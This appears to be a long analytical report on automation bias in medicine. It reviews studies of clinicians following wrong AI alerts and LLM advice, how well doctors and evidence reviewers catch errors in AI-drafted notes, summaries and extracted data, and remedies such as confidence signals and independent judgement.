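Researchers usually study automation bias by giving clinicians cases with known answers and controlling whether the advice they see is correct, wrong or absent. Each comparison between these conditions measures a different effect of the advice.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, used all three conditions. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was clearly dangerous for them. Correct alerts warned about that drug. Wrong alerts warned about a safe drug instead. The remaining scenarios had no alerts, and the students knew this.

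| Alerts | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous drug | Scenarios in which students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students did worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, by 28.7 percentage points for dangerous drugs and 56.9 for safe ones. This comparison comes closer than the others to measuring automation bias.

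Comparing correct alerts with no alerts shows the benefit of good advice, which was 40.8 percentage points for dangerous drugs. Comparing wrong alerts with correct ones gives the largest difference, 69.5 points, because it adds the harm of bad advice to the loss of good advice. A study that makes only this comparison can report a large effect even if wrong advice does no harm. If the students had ignored the wrong alerts and missed 49.1% of the dangerous drugs, as they did without alerts, the difference would still have been 40.8 points.

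The students had little excuse for relying on the alerts. Lyell and colleagues had told them that the alerts were sometimes incorrect and that they should always double-check, and the system included a standard drug reference. However, the students were inexperienced, and no patient could come to harm. Interruptions and longer drug lists had no detectable effect on automation bias, but the longer lists barely made the task harder even without alerts, so they were a weak test of the effect of complexity.

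The same numbers suggest that alerts can be worth having even when automation bias is severe. If a system warned about half of the dangerous drugs, students would overlook about 43% of them, compared with 49.1% if they had no system. A system would need to catch more than about 41% to improve on having none. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which can also do harm, and it assumes that people would respond to such an unreliable system as the students responded to this one.

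### Earlier studies of heart tracings and scans

Computers have interpreted heart tracings for decades, and doctors have sometimes accepted their mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

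Studies of image reading also suggest automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The review rates this evidence as only a signal, because it comes from single studies or weak designs. A larger survey, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, showed 572 clinicians in hospitals across 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. Systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy.

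Experience doesn't seem to make people immune to automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review covering aviation and other fields, found it in both novices and experts and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. Experts may still be less susceptible than novices, because an expert who knows the right answer is more likely to notice a wrong one. Most of the students in the prescribing experiment rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, so their results are a poor guide to how a pharmacist with twenty years' practice would perform.

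### The 2025 trial of trained physicians

Language models raise the question of automation bias again because they give reasons with their answers, and the reasons usually read well. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of doctors trained in using AI, which ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

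Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and the usual medical resources. Twenty-two physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other 22 received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

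*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, gives these results:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

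The adjusted differences are somewhat larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group came with good advice. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points and accuracy on the leading diagnosis by about 37. The actual drops could be smaller if physicians who spotted an error then distrusted the good advice on other cases. Some physicians never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

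The preprint concludes that flawed recommendations degrade performance "by inducing automation bias". The design doesn't quite support this, because the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without AI. Part of the gap may be due to correct advice helping the group that received it.

An earlier trial by three of the same researchers suggests that this part could be large. LUMS, the Lahore university where they work, reports that among the trial's 58 licensed physicians, those using GPT-4o had an average diagnostic reasoning score of 71%, against 43% for those using conventional resources. The physicians who received flawed advice in the 2025 trial scored 73.3%, far above 43%. The two trials used different groups of doctors and may have differed in the difficulty of their cases, so their scores are not directly comparable. But physicians quite possibly did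 better with advice that was wrong half the time than they would have with none.

The trial also provides limited evidence against training, because every participant had taken the course. It shows that doctors were still vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of training, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

The sample was small, but the confidence interval is well clear of zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain how far the result applies elsewhere, because it comes from one country and depends on which three cases the researchers altered and how. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and clinicians would soon stop using a tool that was wrong in half of all cases. A current model should mislead doctors less often, although they may be less alert when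 it does. The same team has since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

### Trials in which AI advice helped

In the trials with the clearest benefits, the AI made the errors it would make in practice, so the results already include any harm from automation bias.

The largest trial is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast screening that Sánchez describes in detail. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two people, the standard method. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. If readers had become careless about scans that the AI classified as normal, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds, but there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.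 Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from calling back more healthy women.

In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that marks suspicious growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither the colonoscopy trials nor MASAI measured deaths from cancer.

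Results are more mixed when doctors have to reason from a whole case. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to use GPT-4 or only conventional resources. The GPT-4 group scored 76% and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier Pakistani trial was also a randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although Sánchez calls the Goh trial the only one, and it found a gain of 28 points. Its preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, says the physicians had trained in using language models, which might account for some of the difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions another trial, in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance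 on patient care tasks.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who could consult it scored 16 points lower, so following it too readily cannot have been their main problem. Medical Economics describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people override advice even after being told it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A hospital that only warns its doctors about automation bias could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

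AI advice may also have little influence on decisions in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's content. This is a reasonable reading, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway. The comparison does not show how physicians would have responded if the chatbot had made a serious error.

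### Better on average and worse on a few cases

In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) found that decision support improved overall performance in most studies, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced.

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital with chest pain. Twenty have a torn aorta, which can kill within hours, and 980 have something more common. Doctors working alone diagnose 80% of each group correctly. The hospital then buys an AI tool that is very good at diagnosing common conditions but detects only 10 of the 20 torn aortas.

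With the tool's help, doctors diagnose 90% of common cases correctly. Of twenty torn aortas, the tool recognises ten, and doctors catch all of those. For the other ten, it confidently suggests a strained muscle, and doctors catch four. Without the tool, they would have caught eight of those ten.

| Correct diagnoses | Doctors alone | Doctors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Common conditions (980 patients) | 784 | 882 |
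| Torn aorta (20 patients) | 16 | 14 |
| All patients | 800 | 896 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%, but two more patients go home with a torn aorta. A trial that reported only average accuracy would make the tool look successful. The net increase of two also understates the harm, because the tool caused four new misses and prevented two others.

Whether the hospital should keep the tool depends on how bad each kind of error is. The tool prevents 98 wrong diagnoses of common conditions for every two extra torn aortas that doctors miss, so it does more harm than good if missing one torn aorta is worse than 49 of the ordinary errors. That could well be true if most of the ordinary errors only lead to a second visit. A trial with six written cases per doctor would be unlikely to include a torn aorta, and a trial of 1,000 real patients would still be too small to reliably distinguish 14 correct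 diagnoses from 16.

### From diagnosis to approving guidance

People who approve guidance have advantages the doctors in these trials lacked. A panel may have days to consider a recommendation, while Qazi and colleagues allowed twelve and a half minutes per case. Its members can also ask for the trial reports behind it and argue with each other. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, so reading one draft quietly should be safer than working a busy shift, although a committee chair with forty rules to sign works in conditions closer to the shift.

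Extra time helps only if approvers spend it looking at the evidence. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people who checked more of the available information made fewer commission errors. *Check the box!*, a study of using AI to choose job applicants, also found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. But Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed to recognise that the machine was wrong and still followed it.

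The 2010 review concluded that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. A panel of sixteen may check an evidence table less thoroughly than one person would if each member assumes that someone else has checked it.

Approvers also face some problems that diagnosing doctors don't. A doctor can compare the AI's suggestion with the patient in front of her, whereas an approver may have only the evidence the AI selected. The AI's draft will usually contain fewer errors than the advice in the 2025 trial, which may make the approver less watchful. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias.

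For these reasons, the trials are better evidence that approvers will sometimes defer to wrong output than of how often they will. The 14-point difference does not measure the share of drafting errors that a guideline panel would miss. Studies of clinicians editing AI-written text more closely resemble the approver's task.

Diagnostic trials also count each error once, which is appropriate when a wrong diagnosis affects one patient. Suppose an AI system produces a wrong dose that would apply to 1,000 patients. If 1,000 doctors each receive it directly and 30% follow it, 300 patients get the wrong dose. If a panel reviews it first and misses 5% of such errors, an average of 50 patients get the wrong dose, assuming that doctors follow whatever the panel approves. The panel is a much better safeguard on average, but each error reaches either no patients or all 1,000. When the panel misses an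 error, the doctors who might have questioned the AI's advice see a recommendation that a panel has approved.

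## What clinicians miss when they check AI-written text

Someone who checks a finished text has to judge many statements, most of them correct, whereas a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis has only one answer to accept or reject. The reviewer has to compare each statement with a source, notice what the text leaves out, and stay alert through paragraphs that read well.

Omissions take the most work to find. The reviewer has to read the whole source instead of the few lines the text cites, work out what the text should contain, and check whether it is there. A reviewer who is short of time will probably skip this.

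Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that reviewing also takes less thought than writing. They write about trainee doctors, whose notes AI increasingly drafts. A trainee who writes her own note has to decide which facts matter and how they fit together. If she reviews a fluent draft, she can accept it without doing that work. People also remember material better when they produce it than when they only read it.

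This argument rests on general psychology. According to Raka and colleagues, no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the AI-drafted notes they sign. But the argument probably applies to guideline panels too. A reviewer who had copied the bleeding figures from the aspirin trials herself would be more likely to notice that a draft didn't mention bleeding.

### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

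A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that tells the next doctor what happened during a patient's stay. Small, Austrian and colleagues studied how doctors edit hospital courses at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, 2025). They used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Clinicians had already written a hospital course for each admission in the usual way, and a tool in the hospital's record system, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote a second.

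Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the summaries without being told who had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, aiming to make it complete, concise, easy to follow and free of confabulation (invented or mistaken content).

| Average per summary | AI-drafted | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
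| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without being told who had written them. Two attendings judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. The attendings preferred the AI-drafted versions for completeness and saw no clear difference in concision or flow.

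On confabulation, the reviewers preferred the physician-written versions overall. They rated the two versions equal in 129 comparisons, the physician-written one better in 52, and the AI-drafted one better in 19. The physician-written version was only slightly better in 43 of the 52, so it was significantly better in nine. The published average implies that the AI-drafted version was significantly better in about three.

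The attendings judged only which edited version was better. They did not count errors, although Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that they "flagged more inaccuracies" in the AI drafts. The study therefore gives neither the number of errors in a summary nor the share that residents caught. When the attendings discussed the AI's confabulations, they attributed many to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The tool worked from summaries of earlier summaries, which often scrambled the chronology. Newer models can read enough text at once to avoid this.

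Small and colleagues infer that most of the confabulations were minor, because the physician-written versions were usually only slightly better. But a summary with one wrong dose might seem only slightly worse and still be dangerous, and the team did not assess potential harm. Their statistical test also treats two attendings' ratings of the same pair as independent, which makes the difference between the versions look somewhat more certain than it is.

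### Whether less editing means less care

The residents may have edited the AI drafts less because they trusted them too readily or because the drafts needed less work. The amount of text they added favours the second explanation. They cut about as much from both kinds of draft but added nearly twice as much to the physician-written ones. Those drafts apparently lacked things that the AI had included, which fits the attendings' ratings for completeness. The percentages also depend on draft length, and the AI drafts were longer. The total number of characters changed, 617 for the AI drafts and 782 for the physician-written ones, did not differ significantly.

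The blinding also counts against automation bias in the strict sense, because a resident can't defer to a computer if she doesn't know it wrote the text. Some residents may have guessed, though. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which health professionals correctly identified AI-written replies to patients 73% of the time, but doctors' replies only 50% of the time. A resident could also let a mistake through because the sentence read well, whoever she thought had written it.

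It is harder to tell whether the residents missed a larger share of the errors in the AI's drafts, because nobody rated the drafts before editing. Suppose a resident removes six of ten errors from an AI draft and one of four from a physician's draft. The AI draft ends up worse, with four errors against three, although she caught 60% of its errors and only 25% of the physician's. The same final counts could arise if both drafts started with four errors and she removed none from the AI's.

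In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers in San Francisco had 22 attending physicians rate AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. A study that collected such blind ratings of drafts before and after editing could show how many errors the editors removed.

The NYU results probably reflect both fuller drafts and missed errors. The residents had less to add to the AI's drafts, and three minutes was too little time to find every mistake in 282 words. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause of the remaining confabulations, along with the prompt, how the tool processed records and the study design.

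Producers of clinical guidance should be wary of judging how well people review AI drafts by how much they edit. A reviewer may change very little because the draft is good, or because they missed its problems by reading carelessly.

### Notes on clinic visits

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note of the visit. The doctor who checks that note has an advantage over most reviewers because she took part in the conversation.

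*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Serious errors in the table are those rated in the top two of the six grades.

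| Error in the draft | Notes affected, of 356 | Notes in which it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Information left out | 64 | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained at least one serious error. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Omissions were the most common error, but physicians rated 11% of them as serious, compared with 22% of the inventions.

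The study counted only the errors that physicians noticed. Physicians reported on a form whether the draft left out anything they would have included, so the count excludes any detail that the software omitted and the physician also forgot. The study therefore can't measure the share of errors that physicians caught, which would require a list of errors from someone else, such as a person comparing each draft with a recording.

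The software company supplied editing figures for 960 notes, of which physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. If these were a random sample of all notes, about 0.8% of the total, or roughly 60 of the 7,545, would have gone into patients' records with a serious error and no editing. The true number may be much lower, because physicians presumably leave a note alone when they have read it and found nothing wrong. However, a physician can also edit one part of a note and miss an error in another.

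Physicians also differed widely in how much they edited. One changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%. Some of that gap probably comes from their specialties, because ear, nose and throat doctors edited far more than family doctors. But it is hard to believe that everyone checked with the same care.

When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they change facts as well as wording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 visits and found that the most common edits concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while only 7.2% concerned language style. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians often either edit heavily or use the AI only for the sections they consider more reliable, so they seem to trust it selectively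 rather than blindly.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 family doctors in the UK who use these tools. Of these doctors, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of their documents. While 41% said they correct nearly all their documents, 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. These answers are hard to interpret, because a doctor who barely checks her notes will find few errors and may honestly report that the software makes few.

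Light editing is also weak evidence that the drafts are good. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 people on the same five standardised cases, and the AI notes scored lower. Raka and colleagues cite other comparisons in which AI-written notes were more thorough and better organised than physicians' notes but less accurate. The NYU attendings saw a similar pattern, which is a problem because reviewers can easily see whether a note is thorough and well organised, but not whether it is accurate.

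### How often readers notice an omission

Researchers can measure a true catch rate by planting errors, because they then know how many there are to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on using AI to check clinical notes, cites a comparison in which physicians working without the source document caught between about a quarter and a third of planted omissions. If a text had three such omissions and a reader had an independent 30% chance of spotting each, she would miss all three about a third of the time.

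Omissions were nearly impossible for the physicians to catch because, without the source, they could notice one only by knowing what such a note usually contains. A panel member who reads a recommendation without opening the evidence behind it is in much the same position. The paper also mentions higher figures for humans, but from easier tasks. AI did no better than the physicians, as the best arrangements in the paper detected 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions, and the more sensitive one also raised more false alarms.

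Whether a missing detail counts as an omission is partly a matter of opinion, because a summary has to leave most things out and two competent doctors can disagree about which of them matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software listed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written hospital courses, and two clinicians judged them independently. Of the 250 candidates, 141 seemed clinically meaningful to at least one clinician, but only 71 did to both.

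Even by the stricter standard, 24 of the 25 summaries lacked something that both clinicians considered important. The figure may be a little high, because the clinicians were responding to suggestions from software and may have agreed that a missing fact mattered when they would not have noticed its absence themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that the standard makes an even larger difference. The share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was.

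A guideline panel would probably agree that a paragraph on aspirin must mention bleeding, but its members might well disagree about whether the paragraph must also say that nobody has compared bleeding at 75 mg and 150 mg. The panel would look careless if an experiment counted the second point as an omission, and the draft would look complete if the experiment did not count it.

### Replies to patients

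Many US hospitals now use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors online. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians reviewed 100 of these drafts and found at least one error in 57. One version of an AI checker flagged 43 of the same drafts, and another flagged 36.

The physicians also focused more on clinical reasoning than the first AI checker did. They recorded 54 errors of clinical reasoning and 16 of communication or readability, while the checker recorded 43 and 37. The physicians' priorities seem right for patient safety. But they had been asked to look for errors, and a doctor whose main task is to answer a full inbox of messages may miss more of them.

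In ordinary use, clinicians discard most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for most of a year and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the figure from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that use was low in real clinics and that nearly all drafts needed edits before a clinician could send them.

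Discarding a draft is a strong safeguard, because a doctor who writes her own reply doesn't have to find the AI's mistakes. But it also uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger analysis, of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians.

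The 57% error rate applies to the drafts, not to the messages that patients receive. Few errors will reach patients if doctors keep the best fifth of the drafts and correct those, but many could if doctors keep the drafts that read most smoothly. To learn which is closer to the truth, researchers need to track known errors from the draft to the message the doctor sends, because counts of edits or of drafts used don't show whether those errors remain.

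### Reviewers who check extracted data

Verifying AI-extracted data for evidence reviews is much closer to guideline production. The people doing it have the trial report in front of them and know which numbers they need, and their results go into the tables a panel later relies on.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful comparison, which was run within six systematic reviews already under way. For each study, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while a parallel process used people alone. Adjudicators then assessed the results without knowing which process had produced each answer. The reviews yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

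| Result | AI extraction checked by a person | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items wrong or missing | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of recorded data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted process was at least as accurate, and it saved a median of 41 minutes per study. For a review of 77 trials, like the one on aspirin, that would be about 53 hours. The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. The two-point difference in accuracy looks more reliable, but the published confidence intervals seem to treat all 9,341 items as independent. Items from one study share the same paper and reviewer, so the true uncertainty is larger. The safer conclusion is that the two processes were about equally accurate.

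Most of the remaining errors were missing items. The AI-assisted process missed about 15 items for every one it recorded wrongly, and people working alone missed about 14, judging by the last two rows of the table. A verifier can quickly check a number against the paper, but she may have to read the whole paper to check an empty cell. GUIDE's extraction errors were also omissions, so this weakness has appeared with different models and different arrangements for human checking.

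The two processes agreed on only 77.2% of items. Given their accuracy, both must have been correct on at least 80% of items, so they sometimes disagreed when both answers were acceptable. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging agreement and classifying errors were somewhat subjective.

As in the NYU study, these figures describe the finished product and don't show how many of the AI's errors the verifiers caught. The Cochrane methods group's position statement, also by Gartlehner and colleagues, cites a review in which AI tools extracted 4% to 31% of data incorrectly (median 14%). As a very rough estimate, if 14% of the items in Claude's output had been wrong at first and 9% after verification, the verifiers would have removed a little over a third of the errors. The studies in that review used other tools and may have counted errors differently, so the real share could be much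 higher or lower.

The position statement reports that people working alone also make errors in up to half of the items they extract, depending on the topic and the reviewer's experience. It still requires a human reviewer to verify all AI output. The trial inside six reviews partly supports that rule, because it shows that AI with a human verifier can match the usual method, but it can't show how much worse the AI would have done without the verifier.

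The errors a verifier should look for also vary with the material. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* tested AI extraction for a health economics review. On average, 13.4% of items were incorrect, 5.3% incomplete and 7.9% missing, but for costs, 25.4% were incorrect. A verifier who had learned from clinical trials to look mainly for missing items would have approved many incorrect costs.

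Some teams have a person extract the data separately so that they don't have to rely on a verifier's attention. Sanchez-Piedra and colleagues did this for their review of infusion pumps, then compared the human and AI extractions line by line. Of the 21 mismatches, three were items the AI had left out and three were incomplete. These gaps were easy to see beside a completed human column. The method loses most of the time that using AI saves, because someone still has to do all the extraction.

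Researchers have also used random assignment to study this work, though with an older kind of tool. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, three experienced reviewers each extracted data from 25 trials by hand, verified the data from another 25, and used a machine-learning tool on a further 25. Trials were randomly assigned for the first two tasks. This design kept familiarity with a trial from making the tool look faster than it was. The researchers used the last stage to measure time saved, so we can learn more from the study about speed than about the errors that verifiers miss.

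### What the studies measured

The studies differ most in what the checkers could compare the text with, and in whether anyone knew how many errors there were.

| Study | Who checked | What they checked | Compared with | Errors in the drafts | Errors caught or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues | Ten residents | 100 AI-drafted hospital courses | Patient's record | Not counted | Edited AI version rated worse on confabulation in 52 of 200 comparisons, better in 19 |
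| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians who had seen the patients | 356 AI-drafted visit notes | Their knowledge of the visit | 142 noticed | Not measured in the signed notes |
| Comparison cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Physicians | Text with planted omissions | No source | Known, because planted | About a quarter to a third caught |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* | Physicians | 100 AI-drafted replies | A set of error types | At least one in 57 drafts, by the physicians' count | Not measured in sent messages |
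| Gartlehner and colleagues | Evidence reviewers | AI-extracted data from 63 studies | Study reports | Measured after checking | 9.0% of items still wrong or missing, against 11.0% for people alone |

Only the planted omissions give a direct catch rate, and that rate is low partly because the physicians had no source. The evidence reviewers did best on the accuracy of the finished work, the measure that matters most to a producer. They had the source, a defined list of items to look for and a narrow question about each. A panel that approves a recommendation usually has a broader question and much more text.

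### Panels and committees

None of these studies gave a guideline panel or hospital committee an AI-drafted recommendation with known errors and counted how many remained after approval. The 15 cataract doctors scored the quality of GUIDE's recommendation, which contained no planted mistakes. The three clinicians who compared AI-written rules with NICE's wording found real errors, but they worked separately, and their judgements were treated as the correct answers. Neither group had to decide whether to release anything.

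A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give panels a draft on aspirin that contained a dose in the wrong unit, left out the advice on bleeding, and used "reduces" where the evidence supports only "probably reduces". They would then record which errors remained in the approved version. They could also tell half the panels that people wrote the draft and the other half that AI did, to see whether panels defer more to AI.

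The main obstacle to testing whether panels miss more errors when they think AI wrote a draft is the number of panels needed. If panels caught a particular error 80% of the time when they thought a person wrote the draft and 50% when they thought AI did, researchers would need about 39 panels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. With 16 members on each panel, as on WHO's aspirin panel, that would mean nearly 1,250 experts. Planting several errors in each draft would reduce the number of panels needed, although a panel that finds one mistake will probably look harder for others. A large hospital group could run the experiment more easily with its own committees, which are smaller and meet more often.

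Tests that use planted mistakes might overstate how many errors clinicians catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an AI judge scored 0.939 on wrong statements constructed by the researchers and 0.827 on a set curated by physicians. If people also find constructed errors easier, a panel that caught 80% of the planted mistakes would catch a smaller share of the ones a model makes by itself.

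## Ways to make human review catch more errors

A guidance producer can change what reviewers see, when they see it and which items they check, and can measure how well they review. Researchers have tested how confidence signals, explanations and the order of advice affect clinicians, but in diagnosis rather than in approving guidance. Many evidence reviews already use two independent readers. Planted errors, written reasons and workload limits come mainly from other fields, and the most detailed plan for checking an AI-drafted guideline is still untested.

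### Warnings and confidence signals

The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. A reviewer who takes the warning seriously has to suspect every sentence equally, which is hard to keep up through a long draft that is mostly right. Lyell and colleagues gave all the students in their experiment such a warning, and most still withheld a safe drug when a false alert flagged it. Because no group went unwarned, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped.

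Reviewers can use a confidence signal to decide which items to suspect. Qazi and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial that followed up their work on flawed advice. They recruited 72 physicians in Pakistan, all with at least ten hours' training in using language models, and asked them to evaluate six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

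The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points.

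The trial tested the two signals together, so it can't show which one helped. The benchmark figure may have done little good. Half the recommendations contained planted errors, so a benchmark accuracy well above 50% would have made them look more reliable than they were. The traffic light is a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. A physician who sees a red light knows something about the case that the control group didn't, and may do better without thinking any harder. That is fine for a producer who only wants fewer errors, but the benefit then depends heavily on how accurate the signal is.

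An average over six cases can't show what happens when the signal is wrong. Planted errors are probably easier for the rating models to spot than mistakes a model makes by itself. According to the plan that Qazi and colleagues registered, one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which in ordinary use would be rating its own advice. Averaging the ratings can also hide a useful warning. If two models rate a recommendation at 95% and 90% and the third at 25%, the average is 70%, which looks like mild doubt rather than a serious objection.

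A signal that marks a wrong dose green could do the same harm as the wrong alerts in the prescribing experiment, where students did worse than with no alerts. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors without a signal. With one, she catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because she hurries past them. If the signal marks 80 of 100 errors red, she catches 76. If it marks only 30 red, she catches 41, fewer than without the signal. At these catch rates, the signal has to mark at least 43 of the 100 errors red to be worth showing. A producer therefore needs to measure the signal's sensitivity on the kinds of errors its drafts actually contain.

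Zhang and Fu recommend that AI drafting systems show separate figures for the certainty of the evidence and the model's confidence that it has extracted and summarised that evidence correctly. The two can differ widely, since a model might copy a low-certainty result for eclampsia perfectly or garble a high-certainty result for deaths among babies. A reviewer who saw only a combined score wouldn't know whether to reread the trial or soften the wording.

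They also warn that a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy, and suggest testing it against repeated runs, disagreement between models, or past decisions by guideline panels. A system that refers every doubtful item to a person could delay sound recommendations, so a producer would have to count both the bad advice that the confidence signal lets through and the good advice that it holds back.

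### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. She can still change her mind, but she has to notice that she is changing it. This might be especially useful for catching omissions, because a reviewer who has listed what a recommendation should contain can check the draft against her list.

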